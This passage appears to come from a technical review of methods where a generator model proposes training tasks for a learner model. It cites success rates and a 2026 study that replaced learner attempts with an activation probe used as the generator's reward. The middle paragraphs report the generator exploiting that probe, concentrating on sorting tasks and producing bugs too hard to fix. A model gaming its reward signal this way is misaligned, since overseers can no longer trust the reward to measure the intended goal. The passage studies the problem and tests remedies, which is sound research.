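| Task written without exploring | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Generator reaches the goal first | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| With subtasks as well | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

The first version judged success by the most common final state among the learner's attempts, so the second row reflects both better tasks and better checks. Adding subtasks also changed both the tasks and the learner's reward. The final score on the apps was close to the 62.7% that Liu and colleagues obtained by training on human-written tasks.

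This gate admits tasks that the learner has never completed, but it excludes any that the generator cannot complete. Both start from the same model, so the gate still excludes many hard but solvable tasks. The generator's one advantage is that it can describe the task after seeing what it managed to do, whereas the learner has to work from the description. The difficulty part of the generator's reward is also still zero when the learner always fails, so proposing such tasks is rewarded less.

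### Predicting difficulty without attempts

Every filter based on success requires the learner to attempt each task, which can take tens of minutes for a software bug. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced those attempts with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen language model as it processes a task. They trained the probe on tasks that the learner had already attempted. The probe predicts whether the learner would succeed in one, two or three of eight attempts, and its output is used as the generator's reward. A separate check still rejects invalid tasks.

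The probes were only modestly accurate, scoring 59% to 66% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Even so, using them raised the share of generated coding tasks in the target range from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3B learner and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7B learner. Training the generator on real attempts by the 3B learner brought the share to only 14.0% and used 53,700 attempts, compared with 22,600 for the probe.

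The generator also exploited the probe. For the 3B learner, about 74% of the generated tasks concerned sorting, whereas the untrained generator's most common topic made up 32% of its tasks. Using the lower score from two probes reduced this concentration only to 69%, and the share of tasks in the target range fell to 17.3%. A stronger KL penalty also reduced the concentration, but it too resulted in fewer useful tasks.

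A more promising remedy was to collect valid tasks that the probe had wrongly approved and train a second probe to reject them. With both probes, 15.3% of tasks were in the target range and the most common topic made up 32%, though this was a single run. When the second probe alone supplied the reward, 99.7% of tasks were valid, but the learner solved 88.6% of them every time, and nearly all of the valid ones shared one topic.

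The generator went too far in the other direction when Wolf and colleagues had it introduce bugs into working programs. They gave a 27B learner up to three attempts to fix each bug.

| Generator and programs | Always fixed | Sometimes fixed | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, training programs | 61.4% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Trained with probe, training programs | 18.4% | 26.6% | 54.9% |
| Untrained, new programs | 72.1% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
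| Trained with probe, new programs | 19.6% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

The share of useful bugs doubled on new programs, but chance could explain the difference because only six of the untrained generator's 61 bugs were useful. The rise in bugs that the learner never fixed is much clearer. Each of those bugs could be fixed by undoing the generator's edit, which would restore a program that had passed its tests. Some of the bugs counted as too hard may have been suitable for training, because a learner with a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt would fail all three attempts about half the time.
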